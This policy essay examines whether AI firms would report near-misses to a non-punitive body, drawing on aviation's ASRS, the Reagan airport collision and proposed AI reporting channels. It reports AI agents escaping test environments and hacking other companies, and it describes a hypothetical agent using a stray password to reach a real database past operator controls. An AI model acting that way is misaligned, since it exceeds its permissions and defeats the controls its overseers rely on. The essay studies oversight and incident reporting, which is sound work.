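# Will AI firms report near-misses to a body that cannot punish them?

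## What a near-miss report is and who would receive it

A near-miss report is an account of an event that could have caused harm but did not. The people or company involved send it to an organisation that collects such reports and shares the lessons, so that others can correct the same weakness before it causes harm. Aviation, nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and construction already have such systems, but artificial intelligence has no widely adopted one. In 2026, governments and technology companies proposed several, and under some of them the organisation receiving the reports could not punish the sender. The most important reports would have to come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. People disagree about whether these companies would report anything to such an organisation.

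The proposals followed a series of incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive. The victims of those attacks could notice and complain, but when a safeguard stops an attempt, there is no victim and the developer may be the only party that knows.

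### Hazard, near-miss and incident

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer with little supervision. The agent's task is to find weaknesses in a mock company network, but the test machine also holds, by mistake, a working password to a real customer database. The password is a hazard, a condition that makes harm possible, though nothing has happened yet. If the agent finds the password and tries to log in but a network filter blocks the connection, that is a near-miss. It would be an incident if someone had set up the filter wrongly and the agent logged in and copied customer records.

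Broadly, a near-miss is an event that could have caused harm or a loss of control but did not. An event counts as an incident if it caused harm or if the system got past a safeguard.

Usage varies. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) drew on nine safety-critical industries in the United States to work out how reporting on AI might be organised. They use "incident" for both near-misses and harmful events. They call a dangerous capability inside a model a "hazard", which becomes a "situation" once the model operates somewhere that the capability could do damage. Neither is an event, and testers can find both before anything goes wrong. Some channels exist only for reporting hazards and situations. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, describes one that lets people report flaws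 to several organisations at once.

The definitions conflict when an agent logs in to the real database, looks around and leaves without changing anything. Under Wei and Heim's definition, this is a near-miss because the agent did no damage, but under the definition above, and that of the US agencies discussed below, it is an incident because the agent defeated a control. A company that applies its own labels can therefore decide how serious the event looks, or whether it needs reporting at all. Wei and Heim cite a precedent from car safety. When the US road safety regulator left it unclear which defect documents manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem in question.

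### How common near-misses are

Safety systems collect reports of near-misses mainly because near-misses are so common. Most organisations have too few serious accidents to show a pattern, but near-misses can reveal the same weak points more often and without injuring anyone. People may also find it easier to talk about an event that hurt nobody, and such an event carries less legal risk.

Wei and Heim cite two figures from medicine. In a 2016 hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, 82% of reported events did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and less than 1% did major harm. That is a little over four harmless events for each harmful one. Shojania and colleagues estimated in 2001 that near-misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events, which is the top of the range of 3 to 300 given in the medical literature of the time.

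In industrial safety, the number 300 goes back to the 1930s, when H. W. Heinrich proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 near-misses. According to *Quality indicators for ICU*, a guideline for intensive care units in India, safety professionals came to call the ratio a "law", although it was only an estimate and nobody tested it for more than thirty years. *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites a much higher ratio of about 7,700 near-misses to each serious medical accident.

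Much of this spread must come from what each author counts. The ratio of near-misses to serious accidents will always exceed the ratio of near-misses to harm of any kind, and "near-miss" can cover anything from a mislabelled syringe to an operation that surgeons halted at the last moment. The hospital percentages also cover only the events that staff chose to report. Fear, workload and workplace culture deter staff from reporting near-misses more than from reporting harm, according to *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, a 2026 paper. If that was also true at Mansouri's hospital, the actual share of harmless events there was higher than the reported 82%.

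Wei and Heim offer no ratio of near-misses to incidents for AI. They say only that if AI events follow the proportions of other industries, near-misses will be a valuable source of learning. It is reasonable to guess that near-misses will outnumber incidents, but without a ratio, a receiving body cannot use the number of known incidents to estimate how many near-misses it should have heard about. If it receives few reports in a year, it cannot tell whether the models were safe or companies kept quiet.

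Another argument for reporting near-misses applies to AI agents in particular. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who points out that an ordinary software weakness gets a patch and an entry in a public catalogue. When an agent uses access it should never have gained, there may be nothing to patch, because the problem is how the agent behaves. If an agent probes a boundary and fails, nobody publishes the attempt, though other companies running similar agents would want to know about it.

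### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim describe any reporting system by seven choices. The table lists the options for each choice and shows which ones would normally apply to a body that cannot punish.

| Choice | Options | A body that cannot punish |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for past harm | Learning |
| Actors | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies or governments may report; a company, a private body, a regulator or another public agency may receive | AI companies report to a body that does not regulate them |
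| Type of event | Safety, rights or security | Mostly safety, with some overlap into security |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near-miss or harm | Near-misses, usually alongside incidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Usually voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Follow-up | Sharing with trusted parties, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing, and publication of general lessons |

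The first choice largely settles the others. A system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but Wei and Heim found that few do, because the two goals favor conflicting designs. The prospect of a fine will discourage companies from reporting voluntarily to an agency that could impose one. Wei and Heim argue that people put more trust in a body without that power. They also argue that regulators are tempted to avoid asking for reports that might make their own supervision look poor, and that such a body is not. The drawback is that it can do little about a company that behaves badly. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

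The entry for type of event follows Wei and Heim's scheme, in which safety means protecting the world from the AI system and security means protecting the system from outsiders. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server is a safety problem on that definition, even though it looks like a cyberattack and mostly security staff deal with it. Several of the new AI proposals come from the security field and call these events security incidents.

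The phrase "cannot punish" describes only the body that receives the report. A regulator, court or customer who obtained the same report could still act on it.

### The channels proposed for AI

The US government has so far offered guidance. In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. ("Super intelligence" is the federal government's current term for AI.) The document gives organisations that train or test highly capable agents ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

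Its central term is the control incident, in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it, so the definition excludes an agent that obeys a command a hacker has hidden in a web page. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". In the database example, the blocked login is a control near-miss, and the successful login is a control incident whether or not the agent copied anything.

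The definition covers actions during development and testing, whether or not they affect an outside party. NSA (2026), the announcement from one of the three agencies, describes control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Its examples are moving sensitive data to unauthorised systems and exploiting weaknesses to gain access. A company working from the announcement could conclude that an escape confined to its own machines does not count. The full document rules out that reading, but it calls for each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, so two developers could grade the same blocked login differently.

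The guidance lists "Notify Government" as the ninth of its ten practices, between coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. All ten are voluntary, so a developer that doesn't notify the government doesn't violate the guidance, though it may break a reporting law somewhere.

The guidance also does not create a working exchange of near-misses. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to prevent incidents. A body that collects near-misses in confidence falls somewhere between the two, because the reports go one way but their purpose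 is shared learning. In November, when NIST published its findings from the workshop, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed incident information sharing among the areas for future work.

The most detailed plan comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition of more than 120 organisations, which published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the exchange would take confidential reports of incidents and near-misses, look for recurring failures, and turn them into practical recommendations. Its aim would be learning rather than "blame or enforcement". The proposal names ASRS as a model.

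Joining would be voluntary. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events members would agree to report: unauthorised access to someone else's system, breaches of confidential information, an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission, and "certain near misses". Members would file a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate", and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. They would also preserve the agent's instructions, its actions and the credentials it held. Government agencies could attend as observers but would have no control.

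Two features of the draft could discourage companies from using it. It contains no formal safe harbour, which is a rule shielding a company from penalties over what it discloses. It also calls for a public account at 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons, so a confidential report may not stay confidential for long. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That is somewhat encouraging, but it comes from a sponsor, and Cybersecurity Dive noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. In September 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments.

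Singapore has proposed that countries share information about AI incidents with one another. On 28 October 2026 its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told a virtual leaders' meeting on frontier AI safety that users of AI run into serious failures and near-misses that reveal significant risks even when nobody is harmed. Many of these may not have to be reported under existing rules, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He suggested a pilot in which interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to record, then test secure ways to exchange it. The pilot would be voluntary and would respect commercial and security sensitivities, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway, the hosts, promised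 expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

Wong's starting point was that most of what anyone knows about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that make them. His pilot would therefore gather reports from governments and businesses that use AI. These reports could reveal failures that a developer never mentioned, and so give some idea of what developers leave out. They would miss the blocked login in the example, which happened inside the developer's own test and which no customer saw. Learning about events like that requires a report from the developer.

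### What is in dispute

"Will AI firms report?" contains three questions, and the answers could differ. The first is whether firms will report at all, which for SAFE starts with whether the leading developers will join. The second is whether they will report the serious cases. A company could report dozens of trivial blocked requests but withhold the one case that would alarm its customers, and its total would still be high. The third is whether anyone will learn from the reports. Wei and Heim stress that a near-miss report needs enough context to be useful, such as how the user and the system interacted, and that AI still lacks agreed methods for investigating and classifying what goes wrong. Developers have also been reluctant to share technical information about their models, which may be what an investigator needs.

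One view is that firms will report once reporting is safe, because they too gain from learning about failures and are held back by fear of penalties, lawsuits and bad publicity. A second view is that firms will stay silent unless something compels them, because they can easily hide a near-miss that nobody else has seen, and admitting it may do them serious harm. A third view is that voluntary reports are useful but need to be backed by a legal duty, so that the authorities learn of the most serious events even when a company is unwilling to report them.

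## The view that firms will report if reporting is safe, and the aviation record

People who expect AI firms to report once reporting is safe usually point to aviation, where pilots have been sending NASA accounts of their own mistakes for fifty years. They argue that AI developers, like pilots, know about failures that nobody else has seen and could learn from one another's failures.

### The case for a confidential AI channel

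In 2023 Shrishak, who works on technology policy at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that catalogues of AI incidents do little to prevent harm because they rely on media reports and so record it after it has happened. Near-misses rarely make the news, though they can show how someone stopped a serious incident in time. Shrishak wanted developers and the companies that deploy AI to have incentives to share near-misses, and thought aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach could serve as a guide.

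The following year, in a Federation of American Scientists proposal titled *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress to set up a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST. NIST writes standards and does not regulate companies, so it could receive reports as NASA does in aviation. The reporting form would allow a lot of detail but require very little, and contributors could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The estimated cost was $10–25 million a year.

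Croxton and colleagues argue that companies would use the hub because reporting builds public trust, wins favour with enforcement agencies and makes the whole field safer. They also suggest giving companies earlier or more detailed access to other companies' reports only if they let the hub share redacted versions of their own. This is probably their best argument, because knowing how a rival's agent got loose is useful to a developer. But a company could qualify for that access by reporting minor cases and still withhold its worst one.

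In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto adds that Congress should guarantee confidentiality by law. Without that guarantee, Robusto argues, incident databases mostly collect cases the media have already covered.

Both proposals protect companies less than they appear to. Croxton and colleagues would let the hub's staff pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, with unspecified steps to limit retribution against companies that came forward. Both proposals would also protect employees who report dangers against their employer's wishes, which suggests that their authors did not expect every company to report for itself.

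In *Safe for Whom?* (CircleID, 2026), Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, drew on his own experience. He once flew into a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy California airport without permission. He thought he had been cleared to enter because another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". He reported the mistake because the report went to NASA, which had no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. NASA also protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity.

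Accascina supports SAFE, the exchange that the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed, but he thinks it lacks a public body in NASA's role, because the participating organisations would run it themselves. He wants the default to be "reports confidential, lessons public", and does not want the company involved to decide alone whether publication is safe.

### How ASRS began

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was on an instrument approach to Dulles Airport, outside Washington, when its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The aircraft hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

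The other airline was United. Its crew voluntarily told the company, and the company told its own pilots. The warning went no further because, as NASA (2021) notes, no mechanism existed for sharing the information with other airlines.

In the spring of 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up its own incident reporting programme. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, the FAA offered to waive disciplinary action against anyone who reported an incident promptly, and against others involved in it, unless the event was a crime or an accident or involved recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

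Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions. People in aviation had supplied the information for that study and came to believe that the FAA had not shared the data with them and had manipulated it or left parts out. They were also reluctant to give evidence of their mistakes to the agency that might discipline them. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes the FAA's later admission that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme.

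The FAA therefore asked NASA, whose researchers were already studying human error in flying, to receive and analyse the reports. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The main aviation organisations, including the pilots' and controllers' unions, agreed to recommend it to their members after the FAA changed the plan so that the database would not refer to individual airlines or give an aircraft's make or model. ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, who managed the project at NASA.

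The change between 1975 and 1976 is the best evidence in aviation for the view that firms will report if reporting is safe. The FAA offered a waiver in both years, but the programme produced few reports until a different agency received them. It was not a clean test, because the aviation organisations had also won the two changes they wanted and endorsed the new system. Still, a promise of immunity was clearly not enough when it came from an agency that pilots distrusted and that would also read their reports.

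### What happens to a report

A pilot who strays into controlled airspace, as Accascina did, can report this to NASA on a form, either online or on paper. To be protected from a penalty, she must send it within ten days. An identification strip at the top of the form contains her name and contact details.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. They first check whether it describes a crime or an accident, because the promise of confidentiality covers neither. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. It leaves the names on both kinds of report.

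For any other report, the analysts combine accounts of the same event into one record and choose some records for fuller analysis. They may telephone the pilot to clarify a detail. NASA then sends the identification strip back to her, stamped with the date, as proof that she filed, and keeps no copy. The analysts remove anything that could show who sent the report or whom it concerns. The finished record goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took charge of it.

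If the report reveals a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could mistake for part of a taxiway in bad weather. After another, the FAA began correcting a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. But NASA cannot order a repair. In the system's first quarter of operation, NASA issued 130 alert bulletins and received 108 responses, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action.

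The other main product is *CALLBACK*, a public monthly newsletter of extracts from reports. It tells pilots about mistakes made by crews at other airlines, the step that was missing in 1974.

Handling the reports takes staff. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that analysts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only about 20% of them. The system's director, Linda Connell, said its funding had been flat since 1997.

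### What the immunity covers

A pilot who reports to ASRS has two protections. The first is a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action under its general flying rules. The exceptions are information about crimes and accidents. The FAA can still act if it learns of the same violation from radar or a controller.

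The second protection covers that case. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current version of Advisory Circular 00-46, treats filing a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude". The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
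3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that she committed a violation in the five years before the event.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

Under the original 1976 rules, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved in an incident if anyone filed a report in time. The FAA came to believe that this kept it from enforcing its rules properly, and in 1979 its head, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end what he called "blanket immunity". The president of the aircraft owners' and pilots' association called this "a blow against safety and a return to ignorance". Bond then settled for a compromise. Today's waiver protects only a person who has filed a report.

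People kept reporting under the tighter rules. ASRS went from about 400 reports a month in its early days to 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The immunity evidently did not have to be as broad as the industry had insisted.

If an AI body copied these conditions, a developer that reported an agent's blocked attempt to log in to a customer's database could keep its protection. The developer would probably not be protected if the agent had got in and destroyed the customer's records, since that would be the equivalent of an accident. The third condition would also be much harder on a company than on a pilot, because one finding against a developer that runs thousands of agents could remove its protection for five years.

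### Who reports, and what the numbers can show

By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports, and NASA put the usual intake at over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of those, or 53%. Private and other general aviation pilots sent 1,418, and flight attendants sent 1,302. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent between 230 and 270 each, and the remaining 672 came from the military and others. Individuals write these reports about their own working day. Airlines can forward copies from their internal reporting programmes, but an employee files those reports first.

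The figures show that a voluntary system can attract a very large number of reports for decades, but not how many dangerous events happened or whether flying was becoming safer. Intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and was back to 106,087 by 2023. Neither change is good evidence that flying became safer or more dangerous. An aviation reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset, which they are not. Reports can rise because flying is more dangerous, but also because there are more flights, the form is easier to fill in or people are more willing to report.

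NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable", but it credits the system with a part in several reforms. These include crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share work and challenge one another's errors, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity at critical stages of a flight. NASA also says the collision-warning equipment now fitted to airliners had its beginnings in ASRS.

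These are claims by the organisation that runs the system, and each reform had other causes too. When an advisory committee evaluated ASRS in 1979, people in the aviation industry named significant safety benefits. The FAA's answers were largely negative, but it was then trying to cut back the immunity. The individual repairs are easier to verify. For example, after an alert about a slippery runway at a major airport, the airport resurfaced it. ASRS seems to find real hazards and get some of them fixed. No one knows how much of the improvement in air safety since 1976 is due to ASRS, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all changed over the same years.

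### Whether the waiver works without a regulator behind it

Supporters of an AI version often describe ASRS as a system without punishment, which is true of NASA but not of the FAA. The FAA pays for ASRS and grants the immunity, and it can fine pilots and suspend their certificates. Justin Philip Flores, a reader of the CircleID article, raised this with Accascina. He wrote that pilots file because filing gives them immunity, and that legislators would find it hard to offer the same to AI companies after the escapes of summer 2026.

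The threat matters because it gives a pilot a reason to file. Let *p* be the chance that the FAA learns of a violation without the pilot's help, and *L* her loss from a fine or suspension. If she stays silent, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she files, *p* stays the same, because the FAA cannot see her report, but *L* falls close to zero as long as she meets the four conditions. Filing takes an hour at most, so a pilot who thinks a controller saw her on radar would be foolish not to file.

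For a developer whose agent tried and failed to log in to a stranger's database, both numbers may be close to zero. Nobody outside the company saw the attempt, and there may be no rule against it and so no penalty to waive. The company does have to fear a leak, a lawsuit or a lost customer, and a report makes each slightly more likely. Flores made a similar point, writing that controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft without anyone's report, while a body that depends on AI companies to volunteer evidence has no such leverage. Accascina called this a "very good point" and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

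But self-protection cannot explain every ASRS report. Many describe a hazard that the reporter did not cause, such as a misleading chart or a badly marked taxiway, and a waiver is no use to someone who broke no rule. These reporters presumably write because they or their colleagues will fly there again. Developers have a similar motive, since the weakness that let one company's agent escape may also exist at other companies.

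Nobody knows how many reports would remain without the waiver, because the FAA has never removed it. Bond came closest in 1979 but backed down. Aviation's reporting system failed when the regulator collected the reports itself and succeeded when a neutral body collected them with a regulator behind it. Aviation has not tested a neutral collector on its own. SAFE would have no enforcement agency behind it and no formal safe harbour, so it is closer to that untested case than to ASRS. The hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed is also closer to the untested case, although one of the benefits they promise, favour with enforcement agencies, has value only if an agency can impose a penalty.

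### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists how often airplanes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport before the accident, and how many of those encounters anyone had reported.

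| Source | Period | Close encounters near the airport | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,700 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | about 26 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports through airline programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
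| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| ASRS database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss and mishap reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The count of 15,214 encounters came from radar data, which analysts working for an FAA data-sharing programme examined after the accident. Airlines join the programme voluntarily, but the count did not come from pilots' reports. The description given by the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, can therefore mislead. In March 2025 she said that the encounters came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal.

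Not all of these encounters were near-misses. Many helicopter crews could see the airplane and were keeping clear of it, which the rules allowed, and some pilots never knew that another aircraft was near. The capture rate, the share of events that someone reported, therefore depends on what counts as an event. The airline pilots' 17.9 reports a year equal about 0.4% of the wider group of radar encounters but about two-thirds of the closest group. These are not true capture rates, because the reports and encounters cover different periods and nobody matched them to each other.

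The ASRS total is very low, even allowing for NASA putting only some of the reports it receives into the database. Pilots at this airport used the airline programmes far more. Controllers, who were required to report certain events, filed 8.2 relevant reports a year, fewer than half as many as airline pilots filed voluntarily. The two groups see different things, so this does not prove that a duty to report is useless, but the duty alone clearly did not produce a full record.

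One of the ASRS reports dates from April 2024, nine months before the collision. An airline crew coming in along the river received an alert about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below them. Air traffic control had not warned them about the helicopter. The captain suggested better separation between landing airplanes and helicopters flying along the river. That crew was using a different runway from the PSA jet, but other reports described close calls on the approach to the jet's runway.

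Controllers at the airport had been worried for longer. After a near midair collision in 2013, close to where the two aircraft would later collide, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, but FAA managers did not adopt the idea. The group also asked for warnings at the riskiest points on the helicopter chart, and the FAA refused because its chart specification allowed such "hotspots" only for ground movements. An automated FAA system flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. In 2024 Congress added ten daily flights to the airport, apparently without knowing about the close calls, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025).

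Defenders of voluntary reporting can reply that pilots and controllers reported the danger and the FAA failed to act on their reports. The official findings mostly support them. The probable cause in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to review the available data regularly and its failure to act on recommendations. Investigators of the earlier TWA 514 crash found that the warning had never left one airline, but the regulator had received repeated warnings before the Reagan collision.

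The reply does not cover everything. The Army's voluntary near-miss system contained nothing about this airport, and the helicopter brigade's safety manager said that its pilots had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. The NTSB has asked the Army to survey its pilots to find out what keeps them from using the system. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the board, listed fear of retaliation at the FAA for raising safety issues. One air traffic safety specialist would not speak to investigators until she had retired, and then described events that staff were required to report but did not. Controllers at the airport, however, said that they felt comfortable using their confidential programme.

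Information also did not reach the people who could have used it. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. When one found out, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events and publish a database of close encounters based on an objective definition.

An AI body modelled on ASRS would have the same weakness, since it could warn a developer about a dangerous pattern but could not make the developer act on it. It would also have more trouble discovering what it had missed. Investigators could compare the reports near Reagan airport with the traffic because radar had tracked the aircraft whether or not a pilot filed a report. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is the log of its actions, and when a developer runs the agent in its own tests, usually only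 the developer has that log.

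## The view that firms stay silent unless something compels them

Sceptics doubt that a developer will volunteer a near-miss that nobody else knows about. The company bears the burden of reporting, while most of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public. A promise not to punish removes one reason for silence but leaves the others.

*The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026) applied this argument to the escapes of summer 2026. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group for which Robusto wrote, argued that whether the public learns of a model's escape "should not depend on a company choosing to disclose", and that the law should require reports of incidents in internal training and testing. Even the outside investigation of OpenAI's escape, by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, took place at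 OpenAI's discretion and within limits it set. Carson was writing about an attack that had a victim, and his argument applies more strongly to a near-miss.

### Who pays for a report and who gains

If a company reported the blocked login described earlier, every other developer would know to check its own test machines for working passwords. The reporting company has already learned this from its own log, but it pays for the engineers' and lawyers' time and risks a leak that customers or a court could use against it. Each company would therefore prefer to read everyone else's reports and file none, which economists call free-riding.

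Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a reporting system for AI developers in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* and listed reasons developers might not take part. A report could give competitors commercially sensitive details, damage the developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Developers may also hesitate to take these risks unless they are assured that their rivals will too.

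Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, since less testing would leave them with fewer problems to disclose.

### A rule for deciding whether to report

A pilot deciding whether to write to NASA compares her expected loss from silence with her expected loss from filing. A company's version of the comparison needs a few more terms. It will report a near-miss if

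*rL* + *c* < *q*(*L* + *P*) + *b*

The left side is the cost of reporting and the right side is the cost of silence.

- *L* is the loss if the event becomes known, through lost customers, lawsuits or tighter regulation.
- *r* is the chance that a report leaks, or that a court or regulator obtains it.
- *c* is the cost of preparing the report.
- *q* is the chance that outsiders discover the event without a report, perhaps because an employee talks or the database's owner notices the attempt.
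- *P* is the added penalty for having concealed it.
- *b* is the company's own benefit from reporting, such as useful advice. It appears on the right because a silent company gives it up.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *L* is $100 million, *P* is $20 million, *c* is $0.5 million and *b* is $0.2 million. If *r* is 10% and *q* is 5%, reporting costs 10% of $100 million plus $0.5 million, or $10.5 million. Silence costs 5% of $120 million (*L* + *P*) plus $0.2 million, or $6.2 million. The table shows what happens when *r* and *q* change.

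| Case | *r* | *q* | Cost of reporting ($m) | Cost of silence ($m) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10% | 5% | 10.5 | 6.2 | Silence |
| Reports are better protected | 2% | 5% | 2.5 | 6.2 | Reporting |
| Reports are better protected, but outsiders are less likely to discover the event | 2% | 1% | 2.5 | 1.4 | Silence |

The second row supports the view that firms will report once reporting is safe, because better confidentiality alone changes the decision. The third row supports the sceptics. With *r* at 2%, the company reports only if the chance of outside discovery is above about 1.9%, and that chance could easily be lower for a blocked login in an internal test.

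The rule also predicts which events a company would hold back. Keeping the probabilities in the third row but raising the company's own benefit to $1 million makes it worth reporting an event that would cost the company $50 million if known. The expected cost is $1.5 million for reporting and $1.7 million for silence. For an event that would cost $100 million, silence is better, with an expected cost of $2.2 million against $2.5 million for reporting. When a leak is more likely than outside discovery, a company that regularly reports minor cases can still have good reason to withhold its worst one.

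The rule makes reporting look too attractive in one respect, because it assumes that a company that has reported loses nothing if outsiders later discover the event. That is roughly true of a pilot with a waiver, but a developer that had reported to a receiving body could still lose customers if a newspaper found out. If it would lose just as much either way, *qL* drops out of the comparison and silence costs only *qP* + *b*. In the second row of the table that is $1.2 million, so silence becomes cheaper again. Where no law punishes concealment, *P* is also zero, and the company reports only if its own benefit exceeds *rL* + *c*.

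### The economics of owning up

The standard model of self-reporting comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In the model, an authority examines people at random and fines those who have done harm. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller but certain fine and is not examined. People confess only if that fine is no higher than the full fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the full fine is $1 million and the chance is 10%, the authority can charge people who confess up to $100,000. A fine of $100,000 deters as much harm as the same system without self-reporting, and the authority saves the cost of examining those who confess.

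If a body cannot punish firms and nobody else examines them, a firm faces no penalty for either reporting a near-miss or staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell assume, by convention, that a person who is indifferent between the two tells the truth. In practice, even the cost of an hour of a lawyer's time would make silence the better choice. Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme always includes some chance of examination.

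They also distinguish two kinds of enforcement. In the first, the authority knows that harm has occurred and only has to find out who did it. In the second, it must examine people to learn whether anything happened at all. When an agent hacks a company, the victim can call the police. To find a blocked login, someone would have to search developers' logs without knowing whether they contained one.

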